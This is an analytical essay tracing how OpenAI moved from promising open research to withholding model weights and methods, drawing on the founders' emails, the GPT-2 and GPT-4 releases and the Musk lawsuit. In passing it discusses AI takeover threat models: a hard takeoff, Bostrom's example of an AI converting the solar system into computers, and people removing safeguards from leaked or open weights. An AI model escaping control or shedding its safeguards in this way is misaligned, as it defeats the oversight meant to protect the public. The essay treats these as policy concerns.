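The Future of Life Institute's website has a copy of Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay that differs from the text now on his blog. That copy is almost certainly the earlier version, because the first reader comment on the blog quotes a sentence about H. G. Wells that now appears only there. In the institute's copy, Alexander named both Bostrom and Yudkowsky as people who worried about a hard takeoff, but the blog now has only "Bostrom et al".

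Alexander also wrote in the earlier version that he thought AI would become superhuman very quickly and be very difficult to control. In the present version, he asks what happens if progress is not slow and control is not easy. This change strengthens his argument, because even a 20% chance of that scenario may be enough to support his conclusion.

His sign of a hard takeoff also changed. In the earlier text, the AI that was as clever as a cow a month before has "solved P = NP", the still-open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

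On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

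The proof came four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, not a month after a cow-level AI. Williams counts several steps even in the final months: a fairly well-known geometry problem in May 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids in September, and 706 results that OpenAI released together in October. This is good evidence against the jump that Alexander described, and it supports Hibbard's expectation of a slower takeoff.

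It is much weaker evidence that the next stage will be slow, because progress can take years and still surprise the people who follow it most closely. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters had put a 10% chance on anyone solving another of the Millennium problems, a set of famous problems with a $1 million prize each, by the end of the year.

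Yudkowsky called the proof a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Williams also considers the opposite view, that skill in mathematics and programming may not carry over to tasks like planning a wedding. Mathematics is unusual because a program can check the answer, which makes practice easier. The proof is also poor evidence about whether AI can be controlled. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did nothing like that, but a mathematician guided its search.

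### How fast the others caught up

Alexander wrote about OpenAI again in 2023, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. By then he objected mainly to OpenAI's speed. The forecast date for superintelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved from 2043 to 2031, which left eight years to solve alignment instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted. He blamed OpenAI for the lost time and for "murdering" an earlier plan to let DeepMind go slowly.

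A reader of Astral Codex Ten answered with a story about a diamond mine that has hell somewhere beneath it. A miner digs ten feet and breaks into a cavern a thousand feet deep. Everyone is alarmed to find hell so much closer than they thought, but the miner has only removed ten feet of rock. In the same way, ChatGPT may have both brought superintelligence closer and shown forecasters how close it already was. The change in the forecast alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

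OpenAI answered the complaint about speed by saying that it preferred an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because there would be less spare computing power for a sudden jump. In Alexander's own version of this argument, giant computers are expensive and hard to hide, so an AI slightly cleverer than people cannot quickly become much cleverer if researchers have already found the easy improvements. He remained sceptical because the plan worked only if companies and governments behaved well later. He also wrote that AI companies admitted they could not really control their AIs, which put the world of 2023 nearer to the slow, hard case than to either of the worlds he had mainly compared in 2015.

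Alexander noticed that the leaders in AI quickly lost their lead. Within months of OpenAI's GPT language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Within months of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, small companies had Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. OpenAI's founders had wanted a world in which nobody got far ahead, but Bostrom had warned that careful teams in such a world would have no time to spare.

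Published research explains part of this. OpenAI built GPT on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, so open research helped create at least one major competitor, OpenAI itself. The effect of open research on OpenAI's own rivals is less clear. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that OpenAI could not have enabled them, since it had not open-sourced its work. But rivals learn a lot just from seeing that something works, even if the method is secret.

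Open weights have spread powerful AI further than papers could. In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj reported that people generally considered one far cheaper Chinese model almost a match for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. That is general opinion, unsupported by measurement, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, a gap of some months is about as long as the delay in Bostrom's example. If the gap holds, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its newest model has perhaps that long before anyone with the hardware can run a similar model and remove its safeguards.

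Alexander now seems less alarmed about at least one use of such models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he observed that most known bioterrorist attacks have killed nobody. He argued that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attack that would have killed one person may kill two. He assumed smaller harms would come first, which a hard takeoff would not allow.

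## How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's founders were discussing limits on openness before their laboratory had a name. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology the laboratory built and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious how to do that, five people, including Musk and himself, would decide. There would also be "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that Musk replied "Agree on all".

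Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an email from that October in which Altman suggested a safety board, with Musk and himself as its first members. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Altman's plan of 20 November would have put this idea into the bylaws and the researchers' employment contracts by requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to the plan's ties to Y Combinator but did not comment on the rule about releases.

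The founders' other writing at the time had no such limit. Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", to suggest digital intelligence "freely available to all". On 8 December he drafted an opening for the announcement in which the company's philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", and Altman kept the phrase in his rewrite. Neither draft has the word "safely", so somebody probably added it in the three days before the launch. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

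### The email from Demis Hassabis

On 2 January 2016, about two weeks after Alexander posted his essay, Musk received an email about the interviews in which he and others from OpenAI had been praising open-source AI. The sender assumed Musk realised that this was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". The sender thought there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous", linked to Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex for some of them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

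The copies of the email that became public in 2024 had the sender's name blacked out. The copy from the 2026 trial, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), shows that the sender was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis had a stake in this, because DeepMind was ahead and a rival that gave away its work would help others catch up.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever six minutes after it arrived, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument about a hard takeoff fairly and did not dispute it. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy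 in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever's answer to Alexander was reasonable, but he did not explain how OpenAI would know that it was getting close to advanced AI. He also gave up part of the openness premise because, as Bostrom objected, a laboratory that may become less open later has not committed to sharing advanced AI.

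That March a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk his draft answers first. He wrote that giving research away was best for now, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The fact-checker also asked whether giving the best AI to as many people as possible was humanity's best chance against a dangerous one. Brockman repeated that many AIs of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, but added that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". Musk thought this sounded good.

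The founders were therefore willing to tell the press that they might withhold something. But Brockman said this might happen with a dangerous technology, whereas Sutskever expected it to happen. Brockman also left out the point about recruitment.

### The Charter and GPT-2

By 2017 the founders had other reasons to publish less. That July, Musk warned Brockman and Sutskever that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", which he thought might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from non-profit research to a for-profit company in 2018 and then to a government project, whose date he marked with question marks.

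In January 2018 Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, gave Musk a commercial argument against openness. He wrote that if OpenAI could not afford to compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "helping them out 'for free'", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. According to Field, Musk passed this on to Sutskever and Brockman and told them Karpathy was right. If he was, openness would strengthen Google, the company OpenAI's founders had meant to counter.

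Musk left the board the next month. According to OpenAI, he had wanted to own most of a planned for-profit company, control its board at first, and be its chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever had told him in September 2017 that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less in the future and to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important. It promised to spread the benefits of AGI broadly, but did not promise to spread AGI itself. The Charter did not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

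The first test came on 14 February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would release a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withhold the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it was doing this because people might use GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, and it quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less. It knew that others could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss what to do.

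OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, nine months after the first announcement. By then other groups had released bigger models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size. OpenAI therefore thought that releasing the full model added little risk.

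Some researchers suspected that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was a publicity stunt, and OpenAI has since played down that caution. In 2025 it said it had been so careful because it was thinking of AGI as arriving in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had worked on the release, denied this (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Asked how much of the decision was based on that idea, he answered "None of it". The 2019 announcement supports Brundage, since it is about spam, fake news and impersonation and does not mention a sudden jump.

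### Investors and a paid product

A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI (2019) set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. It said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form allowed it to raise the money while putting its mission first. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI also said it was working "exclusively" on new technology, "not commercial products". In July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with the founders' promise to work without any need for financial return.

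The first commercial product came fifteen months after the new company. In June 2020 OpenAI put GPT-3, a much stronger language model, behind an interface that let approved customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. It kept the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models, in this order:

1. Selling access would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
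2. The models were so large that few organisations apart from big companies could run them.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, which it could not do after releasing a model.

The last reason is an advantage for safety, but it is also why selling access does not spread power the way the founders described.

That September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Musk complained publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Altman texted him that OpenAI had no hope of matching DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the way to get them with the least compromise. Musk advised him to "at least change the name".

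OpenAI also seems to have rewritten its founding certificate. The copy it gave California in 2017 includes the promise to open-source technology, but in the version Field quotes from the trial, OpenAI will seek to "distribute" the technology instead. Field dates this version to December 2015, but it contains the Charter's phrase about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", so it is probably a later amendment.

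### GPT-4 and "we were wrong"

In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He hoped to do it before Stability, a company that gave away its image generator, or anyone else did. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came out at the trial. Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". One of his aims was therefore the opposite of the founders', who had wanted openness to help others catch up. OpenAI never released the model.

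Five months later OpenAI stopped publishing its methods as well. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the new model's test scores but no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

Even the report's chart of error against computing didn't reveal how much computing OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error with the formula *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *L* is the error and *C* is the amount of computing used in training. It fitted the formula to much smaller models, and the prediction was accurate. The chart set GPT-4's computing to 1 and showed the other models' computing relative to that, so readers could see that the method worked without learning the actual amounts.

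Sutskever told Vincent in an interview, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for sharing less, though he expected that to change. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extraordinarily powerful, but agreed that outsiders would learn useful things by studying the models. The next month, in a clip from Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that openness keeps power from concentrating among those who build AI, but thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models. He did not think the models of the time were that capable.

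### Open weights again, and a new company

In January 2025, as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek were releasing strong models with open weights, Altman conceded that OpenAI might be "on the wrong side of history" about open source, according to Tessl. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that startups and developers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own machines. But OpenAI could not give away a model that competed with the ones it sold, as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

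In August OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a good laptop has. Altman wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible", according to Fortune (2025), which is close to what he had said in 2015. But OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, and no comparable open release seems to have followed in 2026. The GPT-6 models it listed that autumn were products for its own customers.

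OpenAI changed its legal form again in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a public purpose. According to The Fletcher School, investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion.

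California's attorney general negotiated conditions, including one that lets a safety committee of the foundation's board halt the release of a product (Claims Journal, 2026). This power resembles the "second key" Altman had proposed ten years earlier. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but thought it important that the non-profit had kept this power.

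According to Fortune, Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability, noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because the new statement repeats the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also omitted the word.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft went to trial in a federal court in California on 27 April 2026. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI had answered him in 2024 by publishing Sutskever's email as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the main text of its reply, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment.

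The email is good evidence against Musk, who agreed to it in one word. It is less helpful to OpenAI's wider reputation, because it shows that the founders privately expected to become less open while telling recruits and the public about openness. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The judge adopted the verdict, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

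The day before the trial opened, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he wanted "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and that people should hold power over it "in a decentralized way". He called the old worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". The language is close to OpenAI's in 2015, but by 2026 OpenAI mostly put AI in people's hands by selling or giving them access to models on its own computers.

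By late 2026 the government also helped decide what OpenAI released. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that the Trump administration reviewed GPT-5.6 before its July release, the first such review of a US frontier model. In September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released Astra to customers with stronger safeguards.

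OpenAI also publishes some results, including mathematical proofs, from models it has not released at all. Outsiders can check and use a proof without learning how to build the model that found it. This is nearly what Sutskever meant in 2016 by sharing the fruits of AI but not the science.

### Why OpenAI closed

The emails are good evidence that the founders expected to become less open at some point, but weaker evidence that OpenAI closed according to a plan. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to become less open as AI came close to being dangerous, but it stopped describing its methods in 2023, when he thought competition was a more important reason than danger. His "we were wrong" is also hard to reconcile with a plan going as intended, unless he meant only what OpenAI had told the public. And in their early messages about what to withhold, the founders did not suggest that they would one day sell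 access to their best models.

Safety and money were usually both reasons for OpenAI to keep its model weights private, so the cases where they did not both apply are more informative. OpenAI had no product to protect when it withheld GPT-2, and it released the model after the feared misuse did not appear. It seems to have been sincerely worried about safety, even if it welcomed the publicity. When Altman wanted to release a model in October 2022, he emailed the board reasons that were about beating competitors. With GPT-3, OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for keeping the weights private.

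Money and competition therefore seem to best explain the main steps between 2020 and 2023. OpenAI would reply that it needed the money to build AGI safely, and some of its founders probably believed this. The safety argument for closing has also become much stronger since then. Anyone who had Astra's weights could try to strip out its safeguards, and OpenAI could not stop them.

### What closing did for the two objections

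OpenAI addressed much of Alexander's objection by closing its best work. A careless developer can no longer download that work and skip the tests, and OpenAI has something like the process he hoped for to decide what not to share too quickly. Part of the objection remains because competitors matched OpenAI's models within months and some of them published their own models' weights.

OpenAI's secrecy also answered Yudkowsky's narrower argument, that anyone with a copy of a safe AI could remove its limits, as long as OpenAI can prevent its weights from being stolen. But his main objection was that nobody knew how to control a superhuman AI, and secrecy does not solve that problem. Secrecy was only one of the six things he asked of an AGI project in 2017, and he wanted it to protect a lead that would let the project go slowly. OpenAI has used it to stay ahead in a close race, and has sold access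 to its models to pay for stronger ones.

Two of OpenAI's other promises are closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further". He did not say what would start such a period or who would decide that it was over.
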